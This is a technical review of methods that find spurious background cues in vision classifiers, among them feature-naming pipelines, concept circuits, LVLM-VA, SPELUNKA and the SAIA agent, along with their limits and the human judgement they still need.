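*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a simple pipeline for naming features. A vision-language model sees up to five samples that activate a feature most, and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". The model then sees its description next to new samples, some of which activate the feature and some of which are random, and marks the ones that match. The score is

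F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of marked samples that activate the feature, and R is the share of activating samples that the model marked. If the model marks eight of ten activating samples and two of ten random ones, P, R and F1 are all 0.8. In early results, adding heatmaps to the samples typically raised the score by about 0.2.

This check is too easy to pass when the goal is to find background cues. Suppose a feature responds to water, its strongest samples all show otters in rivers, and the model describes it as "otters". If the random samples show kitchens and streets, the wrong description gets a perfect score. To expose the mistake, the comparison would need images of otters on land and rivers without otters. The instructions also forbid hedging, so the model has no easy way to report that it sees no clear pattern. Crowd workers in the class-pair study had that option.

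A model may also describe a pattern that isn't there. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) reduces this risk by having a language model write each suspected pattern as a rule that a computer can evaluate as true or false. If the pattern isn't there, the rule will match few texts or none. Nobody can write such a simple rule for "rippling water" in a photograph, so image descriptions need a second model to check them, and that model can be wrong too.

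### Concept circuits read from the weights

A search can also begin inside the network, with no language model at all. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of reconstructing a layer's activity, a transcoder imitates the calculation the layer performs, using a few active concepts from a dictionary. The strength of the connection from concept s to a later concept t is

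w_st = ⟨Σ_l d_sl, e_t⟩

where d_sl is the list of numbers that s adds to layer l, e_t is the list that t responds to, and the sum runs over the layers between them. These lists stay fixed after training, so the connections are the same for every photograph.

To look for spurious cues, the program finds the concept that most raises a class's score. It then checks how strongly each earlier concept connects to that one, and how often the two are active together in photographs of the class from ImageNet and two other collections. It flags earlier concepts that have a strong connection but are rarely active at the same time as the later one, because a network should not depend heavily on something that seldom accompanies the object. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the program flagged graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues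 had confirmed with real photographs.

The table applies the rule to invented numbers for "otter".

| Concept | Connection to "otter" | Active together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 0.9 | 90% | Causal |
| Rippling water | 0.8 | 85% | Causal |
| Feeding bucket | 0.7 | 5% | Spurious |
| Sky | 0.1 | 60% | Not discriminative |

The rule flags the bucket but not the water, because nearly every otter is pictured in water. It is therefore suited to cues that are rare in the class, such as the bird feeder, and is likely to miss common ones. Photographs from other collections help only if many of them show otters on land.

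A strong connection between concepts that are rarely active together can also be an accident. Chen, Li and Peng warn of this, and in the rest of their work they multiply each connection by how often the two concepts are active together. They tested this adjustment on 50 ImageNet classes by setting the ten most important concepts to their average activity. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22% when they chose the concepts by adjusted connections, but only to 48% when they used the raw ones. However, the adjustment shrinks connections between concepts that are rarely active together, which the search for cues depends on. The raw connections are a poorer guide to what the network uses, so some flagged concepts may have no effect on predictions.

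Chen, Li and Peng illustrate the search with only two classes and don't report how many flags were wrong. A person still has to look at pictures to name each concept. Their method did well at removing a known cue. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% for a sparse autoencoder, but lowered accuracy on land birds on land from 98% to 95%. This step requires training photographs labeled by background.

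### Comparing heatmaps with a written description

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, automate the judgement that annotators made for Salient ImageNet. An expert writes a short description of each class, such as how to recognise an arthritic knee, and a vision-language model applies it to hundreds of images. The method, LVLM-VA, has five steps:

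1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most certain.
2. Make a heatmap of the class score for each image, and divide the areas that raise the score into a few clusters by position.
3. Show GPT-4o the image, the clusters and the description, and ask what each cluster covers and whether it is relevant to the class.
4. Have a language model turn this answer into a yes or no for each cluster.
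5. Retrain the classifier with a penalty for relying on the irrelevant clusters.

The first step assumes that a classifier is most certain when it can use an easy cue. The assumption held for knee X-rays, where the researchers had added hospital tags to half of the images of healthy knees and 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. Tags appeared in 56% of the selected images, compared with 25% of randomly chosen ones.

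The table shows how the choice of model affected the results on these X-rays. Verdict accuracy is the share of flagged clusters that contained part of the tag. The gain, in percentage points, is for the group on which the classifier did worst.

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Gain in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 |

GPT-5's perfect score means that none of its flags were wrong, but it may have missed some tags. More than half of GPT-4o-mini's flags were wrong and the classifier still improved, so a gain in accuracy after correction is weak evidence that the inspecting model judged the clusters correctly. Better evidence comes from 18 people with a background in data science, who picked out irrelevant clusters themselves and agreed with GPT-4o in 88% of cases.

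A hospital tag is an easy case because anyone can see it isn't part of a knee. GPT-4o could not identify which parts of the knee matter, and the researchers didn't intend it to. On photographs of skin lesions, where the cue was a coloured bandage, it rejected nearly everything outside the lesion, whether or not a bandage was there. This is much like the segmentation rule Wang and colleagues had sketched. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that core and spurious features can't always be separated by location, and that experts may struggle to describe what they recognise by intuition.

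The vision-language model also assesses only what the heatmap marks. Adebayo and colleagues found with their planted tags that heatmaps can highlight a tag the network hardly uses. GPT-4o's answer that the tag is irrelevant to arthritis may be correct, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on the tag.

### Searching without a classification task

Many vision-language models rank photographs for a search query instead of sorting them into classes, so there is no accuracy to compare. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for associations in such rankings. Their program captions every photograph in a collection, has a language model extract the things each caption mentions, and merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television". For each thing e, it then calculates

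Δ_e = p_top(e) − p_all(e)

where p_top(e) is the share of the highest-ranked photographs whose captions mention e, and p_all(e) is the share in the whole collection. The program repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data and keeps only differences that are reliably above or below zero.

For the query "person" on a collection of faces, the model AIMv2 favoured photographs of Asian women by 18.7 percentage points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. The researchers repeated the query on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections, which suggests that most come from the models rather than from one collection. The exception was in a version of CLIP, where the association with smiling changed from −8.7 to +2.0 points.

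To test SPELUNKA, the researchers turned half of a set of television photographs grey and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, and SPELUNKA ranked this bias as the strongest. The researchers also used 16 of the things SPELUNKA found to predict which photographs a model ranks in its top 5%, with an average AUC of 0.93. This shows that these things are correlated with the ranking, but not that the correlations are spurious. For example, a ring can help predict a high rank for "jewelry" because a ring is jewelry.

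The obvious worry is that the captioning model is biased too. Parent and colleagues answer it with a short proof. If the captioner mentions e in a share α of the photographs that contain it, and in a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed Δ_e = (α − β) · true Δ_e

Suppose water appears in 50% of all photographs and 90% of the top ones, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.1. The captions then mention water in 40% of all photographs and 64% of the top ones. The observed difference is 24 points instead of 40, but it has the right sign, as it will on average whenever α is greater than β.

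The proof assumes that α and β are the same for top-ranked photographs as for the rest. This may not hold if the captioner and the model under inspection have learned similar biases. If water appears in half of the photographs in both groups, but the captioner mentions it in 90% of the top photographs that contain it and 70% of such photographs overall, SPELUNKA reports a 10-point difference that doesn't exist. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three different captioners, which is reassuring, but captioners trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. If no captioner ever mentions a cue, such as JPEG compression, both α and β are 0 and SPELUNKA can't detect the association.

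### Agents that form and test hypotheses

These methods all use existing photographs. An agent can also make new ones to test an idea, much as Wong and colleagues did when they added fences and water by hand. MAIA, an agent from 2024, uses a multimodal language model to write small programs that find, generate and edit images and measure how another network responds to them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents its successor, SAIA, which also checks its own conclusions.

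SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a network and an object, such as "teddy bear", it proposes cues and tests them until it reaches a conclusion, such as that the network scores teddy bears higher in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then writes ten descriptions of teddy bears in those settings and ten of teddy bears elsewhere. An image generator turns these into pictures, and SAIA compares the network's scores for the two groups. If the scores overlap too much, SAIA starts again with the new evidence. In the teddy bear example, it found that the highest scores came from images of children playing with the bear, not from classrooms in general. SAIA may take ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

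To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors with 18 kinds of planted cues. Each combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when the cue is missing. SAIA's conclusions predicted the detectors' behaviour better than MAIA's did, and improved over successive rounds. But GPT-4 rated SAIA's descriptions closer to the true cue than those of the other methods only about 60% of the time.

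Detectors with two cues were harder. When a detector needed both, for example a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either cue was enough, it found both in only one of five, and in three it found neither. MAIA never found both. This is a serious limitation because a dense network can have several background cues that each raise the score, and an agent that stops at the first good explanation will miss the others.

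SAIA also found cues in ordinary models that, according to Li and colleagues, nobody had reported before. They checked these findings on real photographs with and without the cue. The table gives the average scores, which can be compared only within a row because the two models use different scales.

| Model and object | Cue | Generated images, with and without | Real photographs, with and without |
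|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |

The difference has the same direction in every row, but its size varies. For teachers, it shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 on real photographs. For pedestrians, it doubles, perhaps because people on crosswalks are also closer to the camera or less hidden. Real photographs confirm that the association exists, but they reintroduce other differences between the groups.

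Ten rounds cost about $3, so inspecting all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost at most $3,000, close to the $2,500 that crowd workers received for Salient ImageNet. With two to four rounds per class, at 10 to 20 minutes each, the inspection would take about 330 to 1,330 hours on one graphics processor. Developers would get tested hypotheses instead of labels, though usually only one per class.

SAIA did worse on detectors with unusual cues, such as a preference for women wearing suits. Li and colleagues think the language model's own assumptions limit which hypotheses it tries. Bias in the image generator also slowed SAIA down. When the generator mostly drew men in ties, SAIA needed more rounds to find that a tie detector relied on men. SAIA handled broken tools fairly well. When the researchers replaced half of its image requests with empty ones, SAIA detected this in 80% of those cases.

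*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests automatically generated hypotheses by editing the photographs. On the celebrity faces, five hypotheses passed the test and two survived an audit. One of them, that a group of photographs more often shows beards, counted as detecting gender. On a hard version of Spawrious, a dataset of dogs against different backgrounds, none of the four surviving hypotheses mentioned the location. CLIP, which was supposed to confirm that an edited picture still showed the right object, failed to do so for 2% to 14% of the unedited originals, so the planned check would have counted against correct hypotheses.

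Agents can work from a network's behaviour alone. They might do better if they could look inside the network, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that current tools for this, such as models that answer questions about another model's activity, have not clearly helped them. Making these tools useful to agents remains an open problem.

### Correcting cues when data are scarce

After finding a cue, a developer usually wants to remove it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared five correction methods under conditions typical of medicine, with few images and a very strong cue. Methods that use explanations of the network generally did better than the others. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It generates altered images and adds them to the training data to break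 the link between cue and class.

It was also the only one of the five methods that did not need group labels, which mark whether each image contains the cue. Delzer and Bender ran the other methods once with correct labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a program that groups images classified for similar reasons by clustering their heatmaps. SpRAy worked poorly when features were complex or when very few images lacked the usual cue, the cases where a developer most needs help. Delzer and Bender know of no other widely suitable alternative to labelling by hand, which is often infeasible. Captions like SPELUNKA's could supply labels for cues that have names, but the study did not test this.

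Scarce data also make it hard to tell whether a correction worked. If a validation set has 100 otters and only five are on land, one more correct answer among those five raises accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points. A developer who compares two corrected networks on those five photographs may well choose the worse one. Delzer and Bender call this a significant obstacle to using such networks in safety-critical areas. Many earlier studies avoided the problem by validating on sets with plenty of unusual examples, which a hospital with a small collection would not have.

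### Tests with known answers

Planted cues are useful because researchers know the right answer, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. A hospital tag has clear edges and a name. SAIA's 130 detectors each contain a separate component for the cue, unlike a network in which water affects hundreds of features. Researchers can't tell from these tests how many natural cues a method would miss.

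An agent tested on natural cues that people have already found may simply have memorised them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns of this problem when researchers score an agent on how well it repeats an earlier human analysis. The earlier analysis may also be incomplete or subjective, so the agent could lose points for a correct answer. Wolves on snow and hummingbirds at feeders are well known, and a language model could suggest both without running an experiment. Memorisation isn't a concern for the concept circuits, which involve no language model, but the researchers chose which circuit examples to present.

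Testing on new photographs, as Li and colleagues did, is the best way so far to confirm that a cue reported by an agent is real. It can work even if nobody knew about the cue beforehand, but it can't reveal cues the agent overlooked.

### What people still have to decide

Better models will probably make fewer errors in naming and testing. The jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the knee experiment already suggests this, and both are well behind the models of late 2026. But whether a cue is legitimate depends on the classifier's purpose, which can't be determined from the photographs. Water is useful evidence if the wildlife charity only wants to count otters at fixed river cameras, but a classifier that relies on it will miss injured otters photographed beside roads. A model can judge which cues to allow once somebody has written down what the classifier is for.

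The researchers mostly accept this division. Li and colleagues want SAIA to report what a network depends on and leave practitioners to judge whether that dependence is harmful. Parent and colleagues write that SPELUNKA is no substitute for human judgement when the stakes are high. In LVLM-VA, an expert makes the decision by writing a one-paragraph description of each class. This seems to require the least human work, because the expert doesn't have to judge thousands of pictures.

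People also have to check the model's work, and false alarms are much easier to check than missed pairs. Suppose a model flags 90% of the 630 spurious pairs in Salient ImageNet and, by mistake, 5% of the 4,370 core ones. An expert working at 4.5 seconds per pair could review the roughly 786 flagged pairs in an hour, compared with more than six hours for all 5,000. But the 63 spurious pairs that the model missed would be among 4,214 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 200 unflagged pairs would contain about three of the missed pairs.
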